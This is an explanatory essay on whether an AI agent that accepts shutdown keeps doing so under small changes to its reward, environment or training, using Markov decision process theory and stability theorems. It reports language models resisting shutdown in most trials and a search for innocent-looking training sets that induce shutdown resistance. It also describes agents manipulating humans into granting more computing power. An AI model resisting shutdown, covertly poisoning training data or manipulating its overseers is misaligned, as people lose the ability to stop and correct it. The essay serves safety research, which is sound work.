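# Does an AI agent that accepts shutdown keep doing so when its reward, environment or training changes slightly?

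## The question and the model in which it is asked

An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards some objective. The people who run one usually want to be able to switch it off, and they can test beforehand whether it lets them. *ShutdownMod* (2026), for instance, inserts a request to stop at a chosen point in the recorded run of an agent working on a task, then checks how the agent responds. An agent that stops has accepted shutdown under one reward, in one setting and with one set of learned parameters. Any of these may change after the test. If the change is small, will the agent still accept shutdown?

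Developers routinely re-estimate rewards. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on sycophancy*, was that several changes in the update had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement). This case did not involve shutdown, but a reward that discourages resistance to shutdown could be weakened in the same way.

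An agent's environment can also change, sometimes by only a sentence. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next one would trigger their own shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Adding an instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. This small change made the models more compliant, but a different one might not.

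The effects of further training are even harder to foresee. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for small training sets, of about 150 prompts and answers each, that read like ordinary data but give a model some unrelated behaviour. The search targeted eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, and found 6,575 such sets. In 63% of trials, machine-learning researchers who read a sample of the data correctly picked out a behaviour it would induce, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

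None of these cases includes a measure of how large the change was. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna (2024) used a measure of distance between mathematically described environments. They asked whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one environment behaves the same way in all environments close enough to it, and how fast its safety can fall as the distance grows. They proved that safety persists under certain conditions and built examples in which an arbitrarily small change destroys it.

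### Shutdown as a stand-in for power

Gunter and colleagues narrowed their interest in power-seeking to resistance to shutdown because of how theorists define power. In *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) measure the power of a situation by how well an agent could do from there, averaged across the many goals it might have. An agent that is off has no options left, so shutdown ranks at or near the bottom. Turner and colleagues wrote that "survival is power-seeking relative to dying", a line Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also links power-seeking to shutdown, describing optimal behaviour as tending towards power-seeking where something can shut down or destroy the agent.

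Shutdown is also much easier to observe than power, because an agent is either on or off, while its power depends on an average over goals that nobody has listed. Shutdown is worth studying whatever one thinks about power, because switching a system off is the remedy left when others have failed.

Still, the two come apart. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and only conjecture that agents will go on to gather resources at others' expense. An agent might resist shutdown and have no interest in disempowering anyone. Much also hangs on how one draws the model. Thorstad replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can roam but never leave. By the counting argument of Turner and colleagues, most agents would now choose to go in, though for the people outside hardly anything has changed. (Gunter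 and colleagues could count Dreamland as shutdown, since they allow any set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which people have it under control.)

The opposite gap matters more for safety, because an agent can accept shutdown and have gained a great deal of power first. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an agent obedient if it shuts down with probability 1 when the human requests it. An obedient agent, they point out, can make itself so indispensable that the human has no reason to ask. They therefore define a stricter property, shutdown instructability, which adds two conditions:

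- The agent must ensure that the human is vigilant, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the agent proceed has lower expected utility than stopping it.
- The agent must be cautious, meaning that shutting it down does no net harm in expectation.

Even this leaves room for manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating a person into giving it more computing power. The benefit outweighs the harm, so a vigilant human need not stop the agent.

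Gunter and colleagues judge an agent by whether it shuts down. They concede that this criterion fails to catch an agent that resists at first and shuts down later, possibly too late.

Elliott Thornley's formulation, as Thorstad describes it in the paper on the shutdown problem, requires an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The older notion of corrigibility, from Nate Soares and colleagues, further requires that the agent not deceive its programmers, tend to repair a broken shutdown mechanism, and preserve their ability to correct it as it develops. By contrast, the simplest mathematical models contain no button, and the agent heads for shutdown because its reward makes that the best thing to do. One can add a button to these models by making "someone has pressed it" part of the agent's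 situation, and then examine what the agent does from there.

### Markov decision processes

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states the agent can be in and a set of actions it can take. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a numerical reward R(s, a) and moves to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The reward and the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything the agent needs to remember.

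A policy is the agent's rule of behaviour. For each state s it gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a. To score a policy, one adds up the rewards it collects and counts later ones for less. The discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less: each further step of waiting multiplies a reward by γ. The value of a policy π from a state s is the expected total,

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

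where r₀ is the reward on the first step, r₁ the reward on the next, and so on. A reward of r on every step for ever adds up to r/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.9 a steady income is worth ten times a single payment of the same size. V*(s) stands for the best value that any policy can achieve from s, and an optimal policy achieves it from every state.

Training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy, so results about nearly optimal policies are useful. A policy is ε-optimal if its value is less than ε below the optimal value from every state, that is, if V^π(s) > V*(s) − ε for all s. A policy that does well along its usual route but badly from some state it rarely visits is therefore not ε-optimal.

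Finally, some of the states are safe states, which count as shutdown and which the agent cannot leave once it has entered them. In the simplest case, the only safe state is "off", where every action leads back to "off" and gives zero reward. An agent accepts shutdown if it reaches the safe states. Depending on the result, it must do so with certainty, with high probability, or within a limited number of steps on average.

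### An agent that may stop or continue

An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 faces the same choice at every step. It can stop, which earns 1 once and then nothing, or continue, which earns 0.08 and returns it to the choice. (We can suppose that someone has just asked it to stop.) Stopping at once is worth 1, while continuing forever is worth 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8. The optimal agent therefore stops. It would lose 0.2 by never stopping, and this margin is a first measure of how much error the agent can tolerate and still stop.

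Delay costs far less. Continuing for one step and then stopping is worth 0.08 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.98, a loss of only 0.02. More generally, suppose that the agent stops with probability p at each step. Its value V then satisfies

V = p + (1 − p)(0.08 + 0.9V), so V = (0.08 + 0.92p)/(0.1 + 0.9p).

| Chance p of stopping at each step | Value | Loss against the optimum | Average steps until it stops | Probability that it ever stops |
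|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 0.095 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.802 | 0.198 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.200 | never stops | 0 |

If the agent is 0.1-optimal, p must exceed 1/11, and the agent stops within eleven steps on average. If it is only 0.2-optimal, it still stops eventually, but there is no limit on how long that may take.

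Whether the agent prefers shutdown depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. With the same rewards and γ = 0.92, stopping and continuing for ever have exactly the same value, and with γ = 0.95 continuing has a value of 1.6. The agent is rewarded for shutdown only once but can be rewarded repeatedly in other states, so continuing becomes more attractive as the agent gives more weight to future rewards.

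Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, proved a theorem based on this asymmetry. They considered a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down, and assumed that its goal is drawn at random from all the goals consistent with its training. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a state the agent can keep returning to makes the agent prefer to stay on, provided the discount factor γ is high enough. If there are n such states, n out of every n + 1 goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

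For the stop-or-continue agent, the swap makes stopping worth 0.08 and continuing for ever worth 10. But it moves both rewards by 0.92, which is not a small change. Thorstad makes a similar objection to Turner and colleagues, whose theorems also rest on rearranging rewards. Most rearrangements of an agent's reward may well make it avoid shutdown, but it does not follow that the agent came close to having one of them. Thorstad thinks the worry must be that a slightly different design or training environment would have flipped the agent's values, and Turner and colleagues' model does not represent training. Gunter and colleagues come closer to that worry by asking about small distances instead of counting rearrangements.

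### Changes of reward, environment and policy

A change of reward alters only R in the MDP. One natural measure of its size is the largest difference it makes to the reward for any state and action, so re-estimating the income from continuing as 0.09 instead of 0.08 is a change of 0.01. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of a reward error that can look reasonable. A human wants an agent to shut down, but the agent's reward also gives it some credit for steps towards shutdown. The agent may then do best by staying on and continuing to collect that credit.

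A change of environment alters the states or the outcomes of actions. For example, the stop switch might work only 99 times in 100, or a new state might appear that closely resembles "off". If two environments have different states, defining the distance between them takes some care. It is also a change of environment when a language model's inputs in use differ slightly from those in testing.

A change of policy alters π itself, which is what further training does. The agent that always stopped might now stop with probability 0.99.

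The answer depends largely on whether the agent adapts to the change. A fixed policy behaves exactly as before when someone rewrites the reward, because the reward affects behaviour only through training or planning. A change of environment can alter the same policy's behaviour immediately. If the agent re-optimises, a slight change in reward that makes continuing the better option can switch it from always stopping to never stopping, which is the largest possible change in policy. Any claim that safety survives "small changes" therefore has to specify which part of the model changed and whether the agent adapted.

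### Continuity in one direction

Let S be a measure of safety, such as the probability that the agent ever reaches the safe states. S is continuous if small enough changes move it only a little, up or down. For safety, only decreases matter, so the relevant property is lower semicontinuity. S is lower semicontinuous at a starting point M if, for every tolerance η > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that every M′ within δ of M has S(M′) > S(M) − η. Small enough changes to M can then lower S only slightly, though they may raise it sharply. Upper semicontinuity instead requires S(M′) < S(M) + η, and a function with both properties is continuous.

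The last column of the table behaves this way as p varies. At p = 0 the agent never stops, so S is 0. At p = 0.001 it eventually stops with probability 1, so S jumps to 1. When p is above 0, a small enough change in p leaves S at 1.

What counts as "small enough" depends on the starting point, however. From p = 0.5, S stays at 1 under any change smaller than 0.5, but from p = 0.001, a change of only 0.001 can take S to 0. Lower semicontinuity permits this because it guarantees only that some safe distance exists around each starting point, and that distance can vary from point to point. A stability theorem that gives no value for δ may therefore cover only changes so small that no developer could guarantee staying within the limit.

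An upward jump can also make very little practical difference. The agent with p = 0.001 runs for a thousand steps on average after the request, and few people would call that accepting shutdown. The average time to stop is more informative here. It rises from 2 steps at p = 0.5 to 1,000 at p = 0.001 and grows without limit as p approaches 0, while S stays at 1.

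## A small error in the reward

In this case, the environment stays fixed and each reward R(s, a) changes by at most η, which gives a new reward R′. The agent then retrains or replans until it is optimal for R′. If avoiding shutdown would have given the agent much less reward than accepting it under R, a small η cannot make up the difference. But if both would have given the same reward, any η above zero may be enough to change the agent's behaviour.

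### How much error the margin absorbs

A fixed policy visits the same states with the same probabilities under either reward, so its value changes only by the discounted sum of the reward errors in those states. Each error lies between −η and η, so the value of any policy, from any state, changes by at most η/(1 − γ), the discounted sum of an error of η on every step. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in every reward can change a value by up to 0.1.

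Let π be an optimal policy for the old reward and π′ an optimal policy for the new one. Three steps show how badly π′ can do by the old reward:

1. By the old reward, π′ is worth at most η/(1 − γ) less than by the new one.
2. By the new reward, π′ is worth at least as much as π.
3. By the new reward, π is worth at most η/(1 − γ) less than by the old one.

Measured by the old reward, then, π′ is within 2η/(1 − γ) of optimal from every state. Now suppose that, by the old reward, every policy that avoids shutdown loses at least m from some state. This m is the margin. If 2η/(1 − γ) is smaller than m, then π′ cannot be one of those policies. The new agent is therefore certain to accept shutdown whenever

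η < m(1 − γ)/2.

The 2 appears because an error can lower the estimated value of shutdown and raise that of the alternative at the same time. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the same argument for an agent that moves through a finite decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. If it prefers one option to another by δ in expected utility, the preference survives any change of less than δ/2 in the utility of each outcome. His version has no factor of 1 − γ because the agent receives each outcome only once, whereas an agent in an MDP can collect the same mistaken reward repeatedly. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the margin stays at 0.2, the limit below which an error cannot change the agent's choice falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

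That margin of 0.2 is the one in the stop-or-continue example, where γ = 0.9, stopping earns 1 once, and continuing earns 0.08 per step. The guarantee there covers errors below 0.01. The error that it really takes to make continuing as good as stopping depends on which rewards are wrong:

| Rewards that are wrong, each in the worse direction | Error at which continuing matches stopping |
|---|---|
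| Stopping only | 0.2 |
| Continuing only | 0.02 |
| Stopping and continuing | 0.018 |
| Stopping, continuing and being off | 0.01 |

The third row shows the worst case when the reward for being off is fixed at zero. Stopping is worth 1 − η and continuing for ever is worth 0.8 + 10η, so the two are equal at η = 0.2/11, or about 0.018. In the last row, the agent also receives a mistaken penalty of η on every step after it has stopped, and the two values are equal at η = 0.01. No better guarantee is possible without knowing something about where the errors are.

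The first two rows differ by a factor of ten because the agent is rewarded once for stopping but at every step for continuing. A developer with limited time to check rewards would do best to start with those the agent can collect repeatedly.

Imperfect training uses up the same margin. An agent that is ε-optimal for the new reward is within ε + 2η/(1 − γ) of optimal for the old one. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.0025, the total is 0.1, and the stop-or-continue agent still stops within eleven steps on average. With ε = 0.16 and the same η, the total is 0.21, which exceeds the margin of 0.2, so the agent might never stop.

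Designers can widen the margin by increasing the reward for stopping. In the example, with the reward for being off fixed at zero, they would have to raise the reward for stopping from 1 to more than 1.35 to withstand errors of 0.05. But an agent with a large reward for stopping may stop when nobody wants it to. If the model includes a shutdown button, the agent may try to get someone to press it.

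### Ties

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, analyses how an agent's optimal policy depends on its reward, and gives most attention to the case where several actions are equally good. His main tool is the optimal action value Q*(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. An optimal policy uses only actions with the highest Q*. For the stop-or-continue agent, Q* is 1 for stopping and 0.98 for continuing.

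If the rewards change by at most η, these action values change by at most η/(1 − γ) (Xu, Proposition 2.4). Let D be the largest change in any action value. The equation for Q* has a reward term, which changes by at most η, and a future term, which changes by at most γD. So D ≤ η + γD, which gives D ≤ η/(1 − γ).

The optimal policy does not always vary continuously with the reward. Xu's Theorem 2.7 shows that it does if each state has a single best action and this remains true for all nearby rewards. If the numbers of states and actions are also finite, the policy stays exactly the same until the error reaches a certain size. When the value of the best action exceeds that of the next best by at least Δ in every state, any error below Δ(1 − γ)/2 leaves the policy unchanged.

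For the stop-or-continue agent, Δ is 0.02, which gives a tolerance of only 0.001, ten times stricter than the 0.01 above. The 0.02 is the reward lost by waiting one step and then stopping. A deterministic policy can't do that, because it always does the same thing in the same state. It either stops at once or never stops, and never stopping loses 0.2. Comparing whole policies therefore gives the better guarantee here.

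When two or more actions are tied for best in some state, a small change in the reward can abruptly change the agent's policy. If a rule picks one of the tied actions, an arbitrarily small change can make the agent switch to another (Proposition 2.9). If the agent instead chooses each of k tied actions with equal probability, a tiny change can make one of them the only best action, raising its probability from 1/k to 1 (Proposition 2.10).

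Xu's proof works backwards. Instead of changing the reward and calculating what happens to the action values, he changes the action values and calculates which reward would produce them:

1. Start from the action values Q* of the old reward, and choose one of the tied actions.
2. Raise the value of that action by ε and leave the other tied actions alone. It is now the only best action.
3. Rearrange the equation for Q* to recover the reward: R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)].
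4. Check that the new reward is close to the old one. Xu shows that they differ by at most ε(1 + γ), which shrinks to zero with ε.

When γ = 0.92, stopping and continuing are both worth 1 to the stop-or-continue agent. If the action value of continuing is raised to 1 + ε, the best value at the next choice is also 1 + ε, so the reward for continuing must be (1 + ε) − 0.92(1 + ε) = 0.08 + 0.08ε. The other rewards don't change. With ε = 0.01, the reward for continuing goes from 0.08 to 0.0808, and an agent that was indifferent never stops.

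Never stopping is still one of the optimal policies under the old reward, with a value of exactly 1. A developer who monitored only the agent's total reward would see no difference between an agent that stops and one that does not.

### Which ties threaten shutdown

Many ties are harmless. An agent might do equally well closing its files in either of two orders before it shuts down, and a tiny change in reward might switch the order. Xu would count the switch as a jump in policy, but the agent shuts down either way.

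Xu's Lemma 2.5 implies that, in a finite model, a small enough change to the reward can break ties among optimal actions but cannot make a suboptimal action optimal. So if every optimal policy for the old reward accepts shutdown, every optimal policy for a close enough reward does too, however many ties there are. But if even one optimal policy avoids shutdown, Xu's construction can make that policy the only optimal one with an arbitrarily small change to the reward. Acceptance of shutdown is then fragile, even if the agent shut down in every test.

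The chance of a dangerous tie depends on how the rewards are chosen. Turner and colleagues prove that exact ties have probability zero if rewards come from a continuous probability distribution, but developers do not draw rewards from one. Xu points out that many language models learn from a pass-or-fail reward, which creates many ties because it gives the same score to every route to a correct answer.

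Some of these ties could involve shutdown. Suppose that an agent earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before it answers, there is no tie, because shutting down would forfeit the 1. After it answers, staying on and shutting down are both worth 0, so even a tiny reward for further activity would make it favour staying on. Designers may also create a tie on purpose, as in utility indifference, a proposal to make an agent value being shut down and continuing equally.

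A designer can break a tie in the safe direction. Xu's Proposition 3.2 guarantees that when two actions tie, a suitable change to the reward, however small, will make the chosen one win. He suggests using small extra rewards to break ties, and cites work by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck, who controlled how long a language model reasoned. They subtracted 0.0003 from its reward for each token (a word or part of a word) by which it missed a target length. This penalty can add up to a substantial share of the reward, since a miss of 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.3 and a correct answer earns 1.

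A tie-breaker also protects only against errors smaller than itself. For the tied agent with γ = 0.92, a bonus of 0.01 for stopping creates a margin of 0.01 and a guaranteed tolerance of 0.01 × 0.08/2 = 0.0004. If the developers' estimates of the other rewards could be off by that much or more, they cannot be sure which way the tie will break.

### Smoothing the jump with randomness

Xu's remedy is entropy regularisation, a standard technique that rewards an agent for varying its choices. Entropy measures how spread out the choice is, from zero if the agent always takes the same action to a maximum if it takes all actions equally often. At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus α times the entropy of its choice, where α is a positive number called the temperature. The optimal policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), so better actions are more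 likely but every action has some chance. Here Q includes future entropy bonuses.

Xu's Proposition 4.7 shows that this policy changes continuously with the rewards. If the rewards change by at most η, the probability of any action changes by at most η/(2α(1 − γ)). A higher temperature α tightens this bound, but it also makes the agent choose worse actions more often. With two actions whose values differ by 0.02, the agent chooses the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.02/α)), which is about 12% when α is 0.01.

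| Temperature α | Probability of the worse action, for a gap of 0.02 | Largest shift in probability from a reward error of 0.001, for γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.005% | no useful limit |
| 0.005 | 1.8% | no useful limit |
| 0.01 | 11.9% | 50 percentage points |
| 0.05 | 40.1% | 10 percentage points |
| 1 | 49.5% | 0.5 percentage points |

None of the rows in the table is attractive, because the guarantee is strong only when the agent chooses almost at random and is empty when the agent reliably takes the better action. The last column gives the worst case, and the real shift may be much smaller. The agent's behavior now changes continuously with the reward instead of jumping, but at low temperatures a small error in the reward can still change it a great deal.

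Whether a 12% chance of the worse action is acceptable depends on what the action does. If the agent only runs for one more step before facing the same choice again, it has only about a 1 in 40,000 chance of choosing the worse action five times in a row. But an agent that disables its off switch has to do so only once to prevent later shutdowns.

Entropy bonuses can also make an agent less likely to accept shutdown, because it receives them only while it is running and has actions to choose between. For the original stop-or-continue agent, with γ = 0.9, this raises the chance of continuing at a temperature of 0.01 from 12% to about 13%. At 0.05, the bonuses outweigh the 0.02 advantage of stopping, and the agent continues 61% of the time. The effect depends on a seemingly minor modelling choice. If the model let the agent choose between several useless actions while it was off, the agent would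 receive entropy bonuses there too, and the effect would be to favour shutdown.

### Retraining a language model on a slightly different reward

Xu also tested how sensitive a large model is to its reward. He began with a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. He trained it further on prompts about safety, human values and general requests, using a separate reward model to score the answers in each of these three classes. He made one pass through the data, sampling eight answers per prompt.

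He compared three versions:

- Model-1 was the baseline.
- Model-2 had the same data in the same proportions, and the same reward models for human values and general requests. Only the safety reward model was slightly different.
- Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its training data left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal.

Both changes greatly affected performance on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. Xu takes this as strong evidence that a small change in reward can shift the final policy.

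It is weaker evidence for Xu's theory than that suggests. He does not give the size of the change to the safety reward model, which in his theory is the largest difference the change makes to any reward. A change that looks slight, or is small on average, could be large on a few prompts. He also did not check whether the answers that changed had been tied. He used one model per condition and notes that noise in training makes results vary from run to run, although a second training framework gave him similar results. He acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

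Xu did not test shutdown. The closest evidence in his paper concerns obedience to instructions, and comes from Tingchen Fu and colleagues. They studied models rewarded in training for correct answers to maths problems, regardless of whether they followed the user's other instructions, such as a limit on length. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all the user's constraints fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. That share fell in all four models Xu lists, though by only half a percentage point in one.

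A model could likewise follow shutdown instructions less reliably if its reward ignored them. But these declines were moderate and came after a full course of training, so they are better evidence that a model can lose a habit its reward does not support than that a small change can make it lose the habit suddenly.

### Rare goals and fragile goals

Even if few reward functions make an agent accept shutdown, those that do may still work after a small error. Turner and colleagues show that in many environments, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. By "most" they mean that if you take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its numbers to different states, at least as many of these rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown as oppose it. Their proof covers agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. It shows that most reward functions favour ending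 up somewhere other than a given resting state, and "off" is a resting state.

Suppose that an agent can settle permanently in any one of ten states, including "off", and that each state has a different reward. Across all the ways of rearranging these rewards among the states, shutdown is optimal in only one tenth. But in each of those arrangements, shutdown stays optimal if the error in the reward is small enough. If the reward for "off" exceeds the next highest by g, "off" remains the best state as long as the error in each state's reward is smaller than g/2.

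In any finite MDP, the rewards that strictly favour shutdown form an open set, meaning that all rewards close enough to one of them also favour shutdown. This is because there are only finitely many deterministic policies, so if all those that avoid shutdown are worse than optimal, even the best of them falls short by a positive margin.

If the ten rewards are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, then in about 82% of the cases where "off" is best, its margin over the next-best state exceeds 0.02. A margin that large withstands an error of up to 0.01 in every reward. With 100 resting states, "off" is best in only 1% of cases, and its margin exceeds 0.02 in about 13% of those. When rewards are random, then, the goals that favour shutdown become more fragile as they become rarer, because more states have rewards close to the highest.

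Near-ties like these matter in practice even though exact ties have probability zero. Turner notes in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that many reward functions have several nearly optimal ways of behaving, and that training may settle on any of them. He proves there that a strict tendency to seek power persists in slightly suboptimal agents, but warns that the permitted shortfall may be extremely small.

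Designers, however, do not pick rewards at random, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. A designer who gives "off" a reward of 1 and every other resting state at most 0.5 has chosen a very rare kind of reward, since with 100 resting states only 1% of the ways to rearrange those values among the states would favour shutdown. But "off" leads by at least 0.5, so errors below 0.25 in each state's reward cannot change the outcome, however many other states there are. The share of goals that favour shutdown matters to someone who has no idea what goal an agent has, but a designer who has aimed at a particular reward needs to know how large the error might be and whether the margin is wide enough to absorb it.

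The same reasoning applies to goals that oppose shutdown, since the rewards that strictly favour staying on also form an open set. Tarsney uses this to show that an agent with random goals has some chance of strictly preferring a wider range of options, and he counts survival as one way to widen that range. If the stop-or-continue agent received a reward of 0.12 per step for continuing, with γ = 0.9, continuing for ever would be worth 1.2 and stopping only 1. If its developers then corrected every reward by less than 0.01, the agent would still refuse to stop.

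## A near-optimal agent in a slightly altered environment

Suppose the environment changes slightly and the agent retrains until it is nearly optimal there. Gunter and colleagues set out to prove that if every near-optimal agent shuts down soon in the original environment, the same is true in any environment close enough to it, provided that no other state resembles shutdown too closely. They measure closeness with a bisimulation distance, under which two states are similar if the agent's rewards and later prospects are similar in both.

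### The distance between two states

Norm Ferns and colleagues introduced this distance in 2004. To compare states s₁ and s₂, one takes each action in turn, compares the reward it earns and the places it leads to from each state, and keeps the result for the action that differs most:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a))].

The weights c_R and c_T are positive and add up to 1, and c_T must be at least γ. The examples below use the standard choice, c_R = 1 − γ and c_T = γ.

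W is the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, between the two distributions over next states. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Moving an amount m of probability from state u to state v adds m × d(u, v) to the total, and W is the smallest possible total. If an action leads to the same state with certainty from both s₁ and s₂, W is zero.

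The definition is circular because W depends on the distances it helps define. It can be solved by setting every distance to zero, computing the right-hand side, and repeatedly feeding the results back in. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most c_T, which is below 1, so the distances converge to a single solution, called a fixed point.

The stop-or-continue agent with γ = 0.9 makes its choice in the state "on", and d is the distance between "on" and "off". Stopping earns 1 from "on" and 0 from "off" and leads to "off" from both, so it contributes 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Continuing earns 0.08 from "on" and 0 from "off" and leaves the agent in the same state, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9d = 0.008 + 0.9d. The distance d must equal the larger of these two contributions, and the only solution is d = 0.1.

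With these weights, the optimal values of two states differ by at most d/(1 − γ). For "on" and "off", this limit is 0.1/0.1 = 1, and their optimal values differ by exactly 1.

### From states to whole environments

The same formula can compare a state in one environment with a state in another, using each environment's own rewards and transition probabilities. Jinhua Song and colleagues (2016) measured the distance from each state in either environment to the nearest state in the other, and used the largest of these, the Hausdorff distance, as the distance between the environments. The environments can have different numbers of states, and nobody has to match states beforehand.

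If only the rewards change, each by at most η, the changed environment is within distance η of the original. Let D be the largest distance between any state and its copy in the changed environment. The rewards contribute at most c_R η to D. The transition probabilities are the same in both environments, so one can move the probability on each state to that state's copy, over a distance of at most D. The transitions therefore contribute at most c_T D. So D ≤ c_R η + c_T D, and because 1 − c_T = c_R, D ≤ η.

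A change in the transitions matters more if it sends the agent to a very different state. Suppose the stop switch now fails once in 100 attempts and leaves the agent on, though the agent still earns 1 for each attempt. The optimal transport moves 0.01 units of probability between "off" and "on", which are about 0.1 apart, so the environment changes by about 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0009.

The distance can also be large when behaviour has not changed. Doubling every reward leaves the same policies optimal but moves the environment in the example by 0.1, which is the distance between "on" and "off". Gunter and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity to scale and suggest that future work could first rescale the two reward functions to match as well as possible.

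### What the theorem guarantees

An environment is (N, ε)-safe if every ε-optimal policy (one within ε of optimal) reaches the safe states within N steps on average, whatever state it starts from. If we count only stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, the stop-or-continue environment is (11, 0.1)-safe. The required N rises steeply with ε, from about 4 at ε = 0.05 to 31 at ε = 0.15 and 191 at ε = 0.19.

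Theorem 5.7 of Gunter and colleagues starts from an environment M that is (N, ε)-safe. It states that some number δ between 0 and 1, which depends on M, has the following property. An altered environment M′ is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if

- the distance between M and M′ is less than δ, and
- the safe states of M′ are √δ-isolated, meaning that every other state of M′ is more than √δ away from all of them.

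Isolation rules out states that closely resemble shutdown but that the agent can leave. The theorem also assumes that the safe states of M′ correspond to those of M.

In any environment close enough to the stop-or-continue agent's, every policy within 0.05 of optimal would stop within 12 steps on average. Gunter and colleagues add that a smaller δ gives a tighter guarantee, in which N + 1 is replaced by a number as close to N as one likes, and ε/2 by a number as close to ε as one likes.

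### How the proof works

The proof shows that if two environments are close, each transition probability differs only slightly between them, and therefore the time to shutdown also differs only slightly.

1. **Merge equivalent states.** States at distance zero from each other have the same rewards and the same prospects, so the proof treats each group of them as one state.
2. **Match the states.** Choose δ smaller than half the shortest distance between any two merged states. Each state of M′ is then within δ of exactly one merged state of M, since two candidates would have to be within 2δ of each other.
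3. **Compare the probabilities.** Two matched states are less than δ apart, so the transport cost between their next-state distributions is below δ/c_T. Moving sand between states that do not match costs more than √δ per unit. The amount that moves is therefore less than √δ/c_T, and no transition probability can change by more than that. (Gunter and colleagues leave out the c_T, which does not affect the argument.)
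4. **Carry the policy back.** If δ is small enough, a policy within ε/2 of optimal in M′ is within ε of optimal when the agent follows it in M. There it reaches the safe states within N steps on average.
5. **Compare the stopping times.** Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from one unsafe state to another under this policy. The rows of Pᵏ add up to the probabilities that the agent is still running after k steps, and summing over k gives the average time to shutdown. This sum varies continuously with the entries of P, so for small enough δ it grows by less than 1.

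### When one state becomes several

Gunter and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an environment in which one state splits into two, but their proof, as written, does not cover that case. The comparison of probabilities (Proposition B.5) requires a one-to-one matching in which states that do not match are more than √δ apart. To get this matching, the proof builds an intermediate environment with the same states as M′ and gives each state the rewards and transitions of its partner in M. If two states of M′ share a partner, their versions in the intermediate environment are identical. Each of the two states is then within δ of the other's version as well as its own, so the requirement fails.

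Matching groups of states would avoid this problem. All the states of M′ that share a partner form a group. Different groups are far apart, so the transport argument still limits the probability of moving to the wrong group.

The merging step (Proposition B.4) has a separate problem, because an agent can act differently in two equivalent states. Suppose that "on" consists of two identical states, A and B, and that continuing takes the agent from one to the other. A policy that continues in A and stops in B loses at most 0.02. To merge the states, the proof uses the policy's action in A for both, because the agent takes longer to stop from A. The proof assumes that the new policy is still ε-optimal, but it never stops and loses 0.2.

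The main conclusion still holds when states are split into identical copies. Splitting the states of an (N, ε)-safe environment this way cannot create a near-optimal agent that runs for ever. If some policy on the copies never stopped and stayed within ε of optimal, one could build a policy for the merged states that takes, in each state, the action from whichever copy has the smallest loss among those the agent keeps visiting. This policy would also never stop and would lose no more, so the original environment could not have been (N, ε)-safe. The argument does not settle whether N + 1 is still the right limit on the number of steps, though in the stop-or-continue example the limit of 11 holds for any number of identical copies.

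### How small the change must be

The theorem guarantees that δ exists but gives no formula for it, and Gunter and colleagues warn that it may be extremely small. They approximate the average stopping time by 1/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the number that the chance of still running is multiplied by at each step in the long run. When ρ is near 1, a small change in ρ has a large effect on the stopping time. For example, raising ρ from 0.99 to 0.995 doubles the time from 100 steps to 200.

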